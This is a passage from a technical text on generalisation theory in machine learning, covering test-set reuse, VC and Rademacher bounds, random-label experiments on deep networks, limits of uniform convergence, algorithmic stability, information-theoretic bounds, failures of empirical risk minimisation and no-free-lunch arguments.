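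In practice, ordinary reuse of test sets seems to have done much less harm than the worst case allows. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) estimates that tuning has probably added thousands of further queries. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by the original procedures, accuracy generally fell, but models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* takes this as evidence of little or no overfitting from adaptive reuse. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveals far less about the test set than 1,000 exact scores do.

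That explanation may not extend to benchmarks with many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) study leaderboards on which users can weight several criteria as they please, in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only like log k to keep the best scores accurate over k submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the test set has to grow like √k. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the majority vote, using classifiers that sent each prompt at random to one of two models. The attacker finished first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 95% of trials when the feedback showed the task scores of any submission that no earlier one dominated, and in 49% when it showed only new records in the overall score. The attacks used thousands of deliberately uninformative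 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development.

### Infinite classes

The union bound gives no useful guarantee for an infinite class, such as all rectangles in the plane of papaya colour and softness. But many rectangles give the same labels on any given sample, so we only need to count the different labellings. A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of them. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

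Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have a VC dimension of 4. They can shatter four points arranged in a diamond. With five points, a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest must also contain any remaining point, so it cannot exclude that point alone. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide to VC dimension, since the class of functions sign(sin(ax)) has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

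By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most (en/v)^v labellings of n points when n is larger than v. Rectangles can label 10,000 points in at most about 4 × 10^14 ways, out of 2^10,000. To use this count, the proof compares the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size, so that only the labellings of 2n points matter. The result is that, for some constant C and with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

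R(h) ≤ R_S(h) + √[C(v ln(n/v) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

A finite VC dimension is also necessary for a guarantee of this kind. A class is PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can achieve an error within any chosen ε of the best model's in the class, with any chosen confidence, from a number of examples that does not depend on the distribution. For two-class problems, this is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite. If it is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, and the "no free lunch" argument applies to each of them. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn stress in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) that the theorem is about guarantees for all distributions. A learner with an infinite VC dimension may still do well on the distributions it is used on.

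Rademacher complexity takes the distribution into account. Attach a random sign σ_i, +1 or −1 with equal probability, to each example, and find the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

𝓡_n(H) = the expected value of the largest |(1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h(x_i), y_i)| over all h in H

A class that can barely match random signs has a complexity near zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's gap is at most 2𝓡_n(H) + √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)]. If a class can produce any pattern of errors on the sample, it can err exactly where the sign is +1, so its complexity under the 0-or-1 loss is about 1/2 and the bound is at least about 1.

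### Trading fit against capacity, and using margins

Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik introduced, lets a learner choose among a sequence of classes of growing capacity, such as polynomials of increasing degree, instead of settling on one in advance. Each class has its own bound on the gap, which acts as a penalty, and the learner chooses the model with the lowest sum of training error and penalty. To make all the bounds hold at once, the learner divides δ among the classes. Dividing it equally among ten classes adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the ln(1/δ) in each bound. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the penalty depends on the class and not on how simple an individual model looks, so a class of only three functions has a very small penalty even if the functions are extremely intricate.

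Margin bounds measure capacity by the size of the weights instead of their number. For linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most Λ, on inputs of length at most B, a standard bound is

R(h) ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2ΛB/(γ√n) + √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)]

The bound does not include the number of weights, so it can be useful even for a classifier with a million weights, if a short weight vector separates the examples widely. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a similar bound for deep networks, whose main factor is the product of the largest amounts by which each layer can stretch a vector. The textbook notes that this product can grow exponentially with depth and finds no reason to think it is the right measure, although it correlates with performance in some experiments.

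### Why counting fails for large networks

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2^32,000,000 settings, so the networks it can represent form a finite class and the first bound applies. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the gap is √(22.2 million / 100,000), or 14.9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. The bound would fall to 1 with about 11 million examples and to 0.1 with about 1.1 billion.

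Counting labellings instead of parameter settings does not help much. Zhao shows that a network of threshold units with p parameters can label n points in at most (en)^p ways, which limits the VC dimension to the order of p ln p. The resulting bound is useful only when there are more examples than parameters, which is not the case for many successful networks.

Both calculations include every network the parameters could describe. Perhaps training reaches only a small part of the class, and that part is simple enough for a good bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10 twice with the same settings, once with the true labels and once with random labels. The accuracies below are for networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random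 image cropping.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

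With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%. The networks took only a little longer to fit random labels than true ones, and they also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

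The small Inception network had a gap of 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones, with the same architecture, images and algorithm. A bound that depends only on the class of networks and the images has the same value in both cases, so it must be at least 90 points. The experiment also undermines the idea that gradient descent can reach only simple functions. Zhang and colleagues also show that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

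Researchers still disagree about whether these results require the "rethinking" in the title. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain them, but argues that older theory does. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of degree 150 with a heavier penalty on higher powers, which can fit pure noise exactly but fits structured data with a reasonable curve. Wilson's preferred bounds weight hypotheses by a prior, so the complexity term depends on the model that training selects and not on the size of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that the experiments do not contradict the classical theorems, because these networks do not meet the theorems' conditions.

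Uniform convergence might still give useful bounds despite these experiments, because the models that gradient descent finds on true labels might form a much smaller class than those it finds on random labels, perhaps one with short weight vectors or large margins. Many researchers after 2016 looked for bounds that apply to such a class.

### Good models with no useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that even this smaller class can be too large. They first trained five-layer networks on different numbers of examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. As the number of examples n grew, test error fell roughly like n^(−0.43). But the weights moved further from their starting values, and two leading margin bounds grew at least like n^0.68, so the guarantees became weaker as the networks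 improved. The bounds behaved better with larger batches of examples per training step.

Their main result is a linear example in which no choice of class gives a useful guarantee. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, so this part alone determines the label. The second consists of D random numbers independent of the label, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. Starting from zero weights, the learner takes one gradient step to raise y times the score on each of the n training examples. The weights on the first part become 2nu, and those on the second become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

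The margin of this classifier is easy to work out:

- On a new example, the first part contributes 2nu · 2u = 4. The noise in the example is unrelated to the noise in the weights, and adds a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With D = 1,024n, this is 1, and the error rate is about 0.003%.
- On a training example, the weights contain a copy of the example's own noise. This adds the squared length of that noise, about 32, so the margin is about 36.
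- If the noise in a training example is multiplied by −1, the margin becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets the example wrong.

Let S′ be the training set S with all its noise negated. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, S′ is as likely to be drawn as S. The classifier trained on S has almost zero risk, yet it misclassifies every example in S′.

A uniform bound need not hold on a fraction δ of possible samples, but the excluded samples must be the same for all models. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all samples S, neither S nor S′ is excluded. The class therefore contains a classifier trained on such an S whose error on S′ is 1 while its risk is at most a tiny ε. Any uniform bound on the gap between sample error and risk must then be at least 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only models that the algorithm outputs, all with risk below ε.

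The margin bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The main term is therefore 2 × 6√n × 5.7 / (36√n), or 1.9, however many examples there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter also tested whether the effect occurs beyond linear models. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, although they have the same distribution as the original data. This part of the argument relies on measurements of trained networks rather than a formula for their weights.

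In this failure, the classifier's measured error on S′ is far above its risk, whereas a learner worries about measured error far below risk. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions. They argue that existing techniques are two-sided, and that even bounds usually stated in one direction become nearly vacuous in their examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty such as weight decay.

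### Replies and later results

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that the technique can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model h with a stand-in g and split the expected gap into three parts:

E[R(h) − R_S(h)] = E[R(h) − R(g)] + E[R(g) − R_S(g)] + E[R_S(g) − R_S(h)]

Only the middle part needs uniform convergence, and only over the possible stand-ins. In the linear example, g could be the same classifier with its weights on the noise set to zero. The middle part is then small because g has few nonzero weights, and the last part is zero because both classifiers fit the training data. The first part still requires a separate calculation to show that the noise rarely changes a prediction. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this simplified classifier, and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain why the original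 one works. The two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree mainly about how much of the explanation uniform convergence provides.

Negrea and colleagues also gave their own example of uniform bounds failing, in linear regression with more features than examples. Under certain conditions, the shortest weight vector that fits noisy data exactly has a risk approaching the noise level, which is the lowest risk possible. Yet for any class that contains this solution with probability above 2/3, the uniform bound stays above 1.5 times the noise level. Their stand-in, the solution fitted to labels without noise, does have a shrinking uniform bound.

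*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that rescuing such guarantees requires either a stand-in or a restricted problem. It also cites evidence that many complexity measures used in bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so they don't even rank networks correctly.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) proves a broader impossibility result for bounds computed from the training set and the learned model alone, including margin bounds. When models have many more parameters than there are training examples, no such bound can be close to the true risk for all algorithms and distributions. This is because the same sample and the same perfectly fitting model can arise under one distribution where the model is accurate and another where it is not. The bound has the same value in both cases, so it cannot be close to both risks. If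 a learning algorithm is accurate on certain distributions, even a bound that takes the algorithm into account cannot be close to its risk on all of them.

By 2026 researchers widely agreed that counting the whole class does not explain the performance of large networks, but they had not agreed on what should replace it. Wilson argues that weighted bounds already explain this performance. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that those bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data also receive high prior weight, which is an assumption about the problem. They add that margin bounds still rely on a class of models and are typically vacuous when networks fit their training data exactly.

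Researchers still prove uniform bounds for smaller regions of parameter space. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the risk of every network within a distance r of a starting point chosen without the data, provided small changes to the parameters change the outputs only slightly. Apart from logarithmic terms, the main part of the bound is proportional to r/√n. If r grew like n^0.4, the slowest rate Nagarajan and Kolter report for their MNIST networks, this part would shrink only like n^(−0.1) even with everything else fixed, so halving it would take about a thousand times as much data.

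## Guarantees that depend on the learning algorithm

A uniform bound must cover the worst model in a class, even if training would never produce it. Other bounds apply to a specific training algorithm and depend on how much its output changes when the training data change slightly. They can be useful when the class is infinite or has more parameters than examples. They also show that in some problems a good algorithm learns from few examples, while exact minimisers of the training loss predict badly.

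### Replacing one example

Let A(S) be the model that an algorithm A returns for the sample S. The algorithm is uniformly stable with constant β if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any possible example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ β

For a randomised algorithm, ℓ here is the loss averaged over the algorithm's random choices. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, define the constant by removing an example instead of replacing it. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it can change the loss by at most twice as much as removing one.

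The expected generalisation gap of a stable algorithm is at most β. To prove this, draw the n examples of S and one spare example z′ from the same distribution, and let S^i be S with z_i replaced by z′. The algorithm did not use z′ to produce A(S), so the expected loss of A(S) on z′ equals its expected risk. The expected loss of A(S) on its own training example z_i equals the expected loss of A(S^i) on z′, because z_i and z′ are independent draws from one distribution and exchanging their names changes nothing. Therefore

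E[R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S))] = the average over i of E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(S^i), z′)] ≤ β

The memorising table from the papaya example has a β of at least 1/2 when measurements never repeat, because replacing a stored papaya raises the expected error on it from 0 to 1/2. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. Its class has an infinite VC dimension, but it is much less sensitive on average. Removing one of n examples can change the vote on a new input only if that example was among the input's k nearest neighbours, which happens with probability at most k/n.

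Uniform stability is of little use with the 0-or-1 loss. For a deterministic algorithm, β can only be 0 or 1, since a prediction either changes or does not. Bousquet and Elisseeff therefore use the ρ-margin loss described earlier, which slopes from 1 to 0 and is never below the 0-or-1 loss. If removing an example changes every score by at most b, it changes this loss by at most b/ρ.

They also prove a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If b is now the constant for removing an example and M is the largest possible loss,

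R ≤ R_S + 2b + (4nb + M)√[ln(1/δ)/(2n)]

This works well when b shrinks like 1/n. If b shrinks only like 1/√n, the last term does not shrink at all.

### How a penalty makes the minimiser stable

Suppose the algorithm minimises R_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², where w is the parameter vector and ‖w‖ is its length. Let the loss be convex in w and L-Lipschitz, meaning that moving w by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. The penalty makes the criterion strongly convex, so the criterion exceeds its minimum by at least λr²/2 at a distance r from its minimiser.

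Let w and w′ be the minimisers for S and S′, a distance r apart. The criterion for S is at least λr²/2 higher at w′ than at w, and the criterion for S′ is at least λr²/2 higher at w than at w′. When we add these two inequalities, everything the two criteria share cancels. What remains is the losses on the two examples that differ, each divided by n, and each of these losses changes by at most Lr between w and w′. Therefore

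λr² ≤ 2Lr/n, so r ≤ 2L/(λn) and β ≤ 2L²/(λn)

A larger λ makes the minimiser more stable but fits the data less closely. If the best parameter vector has length at most B, its penalty is at most λB²/2, and the expected excess risk over that vector is at most λB²/2 + 2L²/(λn). This bound is smallest at λ = 2L/(B√n), where it equals 2LB/√n. With L = B = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.02, regardless of the number of parameters. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that a uniformly stable algorithm has to depart significantly from pure minimisation of the training error and make some extra training errors.

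### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent can be stable without any penalty. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, assume that the loss is convex, L-Lipschitz and smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most s times the distance moved. If none of the step sizes α_1, …, α_T exceeds 2/s, then

β ≤ (2L²/n) × (α_1 + … + α_T)

The proof compares two runs, one on S and one on S′, that pick examples in the same random order. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. The distance between their parameters then doesn't grow, because a gradient step of this size on a smooth convex loss never moves two points further apart. With probability 1/n, the runs use the two examples that differ, and the distance grows by at most 2αL. The distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per step on average, and the change in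 loss is at most L times the final distance.

The bound depends on the sum of the step sizes and not on the number of parameters. If the loss is also strongly convex with constant λ, for instance because it includes a penalty, each step on a shared example brings the parameters of the two runs closer together, and β stays below 2L²/(λn) however long training lasts. Without strong convexity, long runs need smaller steps. Hardt and colleagues choose the step size that best balances stability against optimisation error. For the average of the parameters over T steps, they obtain an expected excess risk of at most (DL/√n)√[(n + 2T)/T], where D bounds the distance from the starting point to the minimiser. The second factor is √3 after n steps and approaches √2 in very long runs. But their step size shrinks as T grows, so the step sizes never sum to more than about 0.7D√n/L.

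The bound is much weaker for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. A gradient step can then move two points apart by a factor of up to 1 + αs, so once the runs differ, every later step may amplify the difference. With a constant step size, the bound grows exponentially. Hardt and colleagues avoid this by letting the step size shrink like c/t, where t counts the steps. They also use the fact that a run usually takes many steps before it first reaches the example that differs. For losses between 0 and 1, they obtain

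β ≤ [(1 + 1/(sc))/(n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(sc + 1)) × T^(sc/(sc + 1))

With 50,000 examples, ten passes through the data, L = 1 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.028 if s = 2, but it rises to 3.3 if s = 20, which makes it vacuous. Gradient descent on the full training set uses every example at the first step, so there is no delay before it encounters a given example, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for it in the non-convex case.

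Their experiments suggest that these bounds are too pessimistic. They trained pairs of networks on datasets that differed in one example. On CIFAR-10, with constant step sizes, the distance between the parameters of each pair grew more slowly than linearly, and halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. The parameter distance and the gap often rose together.

Even knowing β exactly would not explain why networks do well on real labels, because β has to cover all possible samples, including those with random labels. The small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had a 90-point gap on random labels, so β for the error rate must be at least about 0.9, although the gap on true labels was only 14 points.

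### Information about the sample

A measure that depends on the data distribution can distinguish these two cases. The mutual information I(W;S) is the amount by which knowing the learned parameters W reduces uncertainty about the sample S. It is zero if W is independent of S, and at most ln k if the algorithm has only k possible outputs. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

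|E[R(W) − R_S(W)]| ≤ √[2σ²I(W;S)/n]

if the loss of every fixed model is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. This means that the expected value of e^(t(ℓ − E[ℓ])) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t, so large deviations are at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any loss between 0 and 1 qualifies with σ = 1/2, and some unbounded losses also qualify.

To derive the bound, let g be the gap R(W) − R_S(W), and imagine pairing W with a fresh sample that the algorithm did not use. The average of g would then be zero, and g would be sub-Gaussian with scale σ/√n. A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, limits how far the dependence between W and S can shift this average. For any t > 0,

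t × E[g] ≤ I(W;S) + t²σ²/(2n)

Dividing by t and setting t = √(2nI(W;S))/σ gives the bound, and the same argument applied to −g covers gaps in the other direction.

For a choice among 1,000 saved checkpoints, I(W;S) is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The expected gap on 10,000 held-out examples is then at most 1.9 points, close to the 2.3 points from the union bound. For Zhang and colleagues' network, an expected gap of 90 points on 50,000 random labels would require I(W;S) to be at least 81,000 nats, of the 115,000 in the labels. A gap of 14 points would require at least 2,000 nats.

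I(W;S) depends on the unknown data distribution, so it can't be computed from the training data alone. The bound also covers only the expected gap. For a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky require a sample size that includes a term proportional to I(W;S)/δ, so moving from 90% to 99% confidence multiplies that term by ten.

Continuous parameters cause a more serious problem. The exact average of n real-valued measurements has infinite mutual information with them, although it is a very stable estimate. Rounding the parameters makes the information finite but brings the number of parameters d back into the bound, which becomes √[(2σ²d/n) ln(2B√(dn))] for parameter vectors of length at most B. With a million parameters, 10,000 examples, B = 1 and σ = 1/2, the bound is about 25. Adding random noise to the learned parameters can also limit the information. Simeone and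 Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, add that such bounds give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input.

### When exact minimisers predict badly

In two-class classification, if some algorithm can learn a hypothesis class whatever the distribution, empirical risk minimisation can too. In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) showed that some problems outside this setting are learnable, but not by minimising the training loss. They also proved that every learnable problem has a stable learning rule whose training loss approaches the minimum as the sample grows.

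Their counterexample belongs to stochastic convex optimisation, where the parameters w lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and each example defines a convex, 1-Lipschitz loss. One pass of stochastic gradient descent learns every such problem from a number of examples that does not depend on d. As *Lectures on optimization* (2026) explains, the gradient on a fresh example is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk, so the algorithm minimises the risk directly.

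The proof tracks the squared distance from the current parameters w_t to the best ones, w\*. A step with gradient g changes this distance by at most −2α g·(w_t − w\*) + α²L². Because the example is fresh and the risk is convex, the expected value of g·(w_t − w\*) is at least the current excess risk. The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot become negative, so summing over n steps bounds the average excess risk by D²/(2αn) + αL²/2. This equals DL/√n when α = D/(L√n). With D = L = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.01.

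Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, gives a simple problem in which an exact minimiser does far worse. It uses a set U of at least 2^(d/6) vectors of length 1, chosen so that the inner product of any two is at most 1/2. Such large sets exist because high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many well-separated directions. Each example is a random subset V of U that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and its loss is

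ℓ(w, V) = the larger of 1/2 and the highest value of u·w over all u in V

This is a maximum of linear functions with slope at most 1, so it is convex and 1-Lipschitz. The loss is never below 1/2 and equals 1/2 at the origin on every example, so the origin has the lowest possible risk. A vector u in U has a loss of 1 on the examples that contain it and 1/2 on the others, so its risk is 3/4.

In a sample of n ≤ d/6 examples, the probability that a given vector u appears in no example is 2^(−n). Since U has at least 2^(d/6) members, the probability that at least one of them appears in no example is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Such a vector minimises the training loss exactly, with the lowest possible value of 1/2, but its risk is 1/4 above the minimum. With 100 examples in 1,200 dimensions, about 2^100 vectors on average appear in no example.

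The origin is also a minimiser, but the training loss alone does not distinguish it from the others. Adding the squared-length penalty selects the origin, and stochastic gradient descent started there stays there because the loss is flat around it. Feldman also builds a smooth version of the loss with an excess risk of 1/128, so the difficulty does not depend on kinks. Penalising the sum of the absolute values of the parameters does not help in general, because that penalty is not strongly convex.

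In *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023) settled how many examples exact minimisers need in the worst case. The table compares the number needed for an accuracy of ε, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Guarantee | Examples needed | For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of stochastic gradient descent, or a suitable squared-length penalty, succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
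| Every exact minimiser succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Training loss is close to risk throughout the ball | d/ε² | 10 billion |

These results describe the worst case among convex problems. For linear predictors with weight vectors of small norm, bounded inputs and a Lipschitz loss such as the hinge, every exact minimiser does well out of sample, because the uniform bounds, like the earlier margin bound, do not depend on the dimension d.

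Feldman's problem also has good minimisers, and a learner might still find one. Feldman left open whether a bad minimiser could be the only one when the dimension is proportional to the sample size. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proved that it can. Its problem has 6n dimensions and a unique minimiser, whose excess risk, with probability at least 1/2, stays above a fixed positive constant however large n is. The same is true of all parameters whose training loss is within about n^(−3/2) of the minimum. The counterexample of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues could also have a unique bad minimiser, but it needed a dimension exponential in n, and some parameters with almost the same training loss predicted well.

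Burla and Livni split the parameters into two blocks. The first has a loss like Feldman's. The second has a linear term that differs between examples, so minimising the training loss makes this block a record of which examples are in the sample. A convex term links the blocks. It depends on which possible sample best matches the record, and is lower when the first block points in a direction that that sample has missed. At the minimiser, the first block therefore points in a direction with low training loss and high risk. Adding random noise to Feldman's loss would not be enough, because the noise would have to favour a bad direction that depends on the whole sample.

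### How low the training loss should go

The result of Burla and Livni also limits how long gradient descent can safely run. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, full-batch gradient descent can reach an excess risk of about 0.01 by taking 100 million steps of size 0.000001, which add up to 100. If the step sizes add up to 10,000, the excess risk is at least about 0.1 on some problems, and if they add up to a million, it can be as high as a constant. The best known upper bound on the generalisation gap is larger than these lower bounds, so the exact rate is still unknown.

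Gradient descent can also fail with more ordinary settings. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (2024) shows that n full-batch steps of size about 1/√n can overfit badly in about n² dimensions. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) shows that gradient descent with common settings can do no better than the worst exact minimiser.

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that a second pass of stochastic gradient descent can raise the excess risk from about 1/√n to a constant when the step size is about 1/√n, the best choice for one pass. After the first pass, the parameters depend on every example, so the gradients are no longer unbiased estimates of the risk's gradient, and later steps can move towards a solution that suits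 only this sample. This can happen only if the loss has kinks. For smooth convex losses, the bound of Hardt and colleagues limits the expected gap after two passes at this step size to 4L²/√n.

In some problems, the training loss is a poor guide to risk even during the first pass. Vansover-Hager and colleagues also construct a problem in which one pass gives nearly the lowest possible risk but leaves the training loss a constant amount above its minimum. The model does better on new data than on its training set. No bound on the size of the gap between training loss and risk can explain this success, because the gap is large. For example, the mutual-information bound can hold only if I(W;S) is at least proportional to n.

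With 10,000 examples, some solution with a training loss within about 0.01 of the minimum always predicts well in this setting, and a suitable penalty will find one. Within about 0.000001 of the minimum, there may be no solution that predicts well. Burla and Livni leave open what happens between these two levels, and they stress that their result shows only that such problems exist, not that they are typical. The result still disproves the general rule that lower training loss is better, even for convex losses. Minimising the training loss as far as possible is safe when a useful uniform bound covers the class. Without such a bound, a low training loss is evidence of low risk only when combined with facts about the algorithm that reached it, such as its penalty, its step sizes and the number of times it used each example.

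## The prior implied by a penalty and a choice of coordinates

A penalty on large weights makes the minimiser of a training criterion stable and makes the learner favour some functions over others. Every learner needs some preference like this. For log loss, Bayesian statistics describes the preference by treating the penalty as a prior. That prior depends on both the penalty and the coordinates used to describe the function.

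### Why some preference is unavoidable

The textbook "no free lunch" theorem described earlier says that for each learner there is a distribution on which it performs badly. An older version, due to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer, averages over all problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state it for two labels and a finite number of possible inputs. If all learning problems are equally likely and the sample is smaller than the number of possible inputs, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside its training sample.

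This is because, as in the textbook proof, any guess about an input outside the sample is right under exactly half of the possible labellings. A learner that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in the data therefore does as well on average as one that follows it.

Choosing a small hypothesis class does not avoid the problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with arithmetic modulo 19, in which only the remainder after division by 19 counts. The unknown function f takes values from 0 to 18, and the data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit the data, but the first predicts f(0) = 0 and the second predicts f(0) = 9. The first belongs to the class of functions ax + b, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 361 members, so the bound for finite classes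 is the same for both. Of the 19^16 functions that fit the data, exactly 19^15 give each possible value of f(0).

A learner cannot get the preference from earlier problems either, unless it already assumes that new problems will resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues prove this by applying the same count to sequences of problems. In their evolutionary version, a population starts with equal numbers of creatures following each possible function, and only those that give the right answer survive each day. The survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

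Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every learner that uses only data needs a bias, but they reject Wolpert's conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent. Giving equal weight to all labellings makes the known labels uninformative about the others, so it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They add that many standard methods take a hypothesis class as input alongside the data. Learning theory can then show that minimising the training error is better than maximising it, relative to the class the user supplies.

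### Real data are far from uniform

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real datasets look nothing like uniform draws. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) programs of at most n − k bits, so at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than themselves. The probability that a uniformly drawn string has a program even 1,000 bits shorter than itself is therefore below 10^(−300).

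Goldblum and colleagues compressed a set of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB, including the decompression program. The shuffled data compressed only to 836.7 MB, so much of the saving came from the order of the text rather than from a wasteful file format. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 GB before shuffling and 9.69 GB after. Prediction also requires structure in the labels, which they found by using trained networks to compress the labels of image and tabular datasets. In another test, they arranged tabular data, such as records of airline delays, as the pixels of an image. A small network designed for pictures still predicted the labels well, although neighbouring pixels had no special relation to each other.

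The inputs are not uniform either. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) points out that the textbook theorem assumes all inputs are equally likely and no longer holds in its original form when the input distribution is concentrated enough.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued for a single bias towards compressible problems in place of a separate bias for each field. But compressibility depends on the language. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that any prior can be turned into a code that gives a string of prior probability q a length of about log₂(1/q) bits, so any preference can count as a preference for short descriptions. Wilson replies that a compiler from one programming language to another would typically take up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to a dataset of terabytes. This is a good answer for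 large datasets, but it doesn't help with the three data points above, where a kilobyte is far more than the difference in length between the two formulas.

The compression results rule out a uniform prior but do not identify the right one. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, which compares methods by their error on held-out data. Scientists' preference for cross-validation must correspond to some bias about which target functions are likely.

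### Reading a penalty as a prior

Suppose that a model with parameters w gives each training label y_i a probability p(y_i | x_i, w). By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w, meaning its density after the data are known, is proportional to the prior density times the product of these probabilities. Taking minus the logarithm gives

−ln posterior(w) = (total log loss of w) − ln prior(w) + constant

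Training that minimises the total log loss plus a penalty Ω(w) finds the mode of the posterior for a prior proportional to e^(−Ω(w)). Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, note that most standard criteria have this form. These include squared error, which is the log loss of a model with normally distributed noise, up to scale and a constant.

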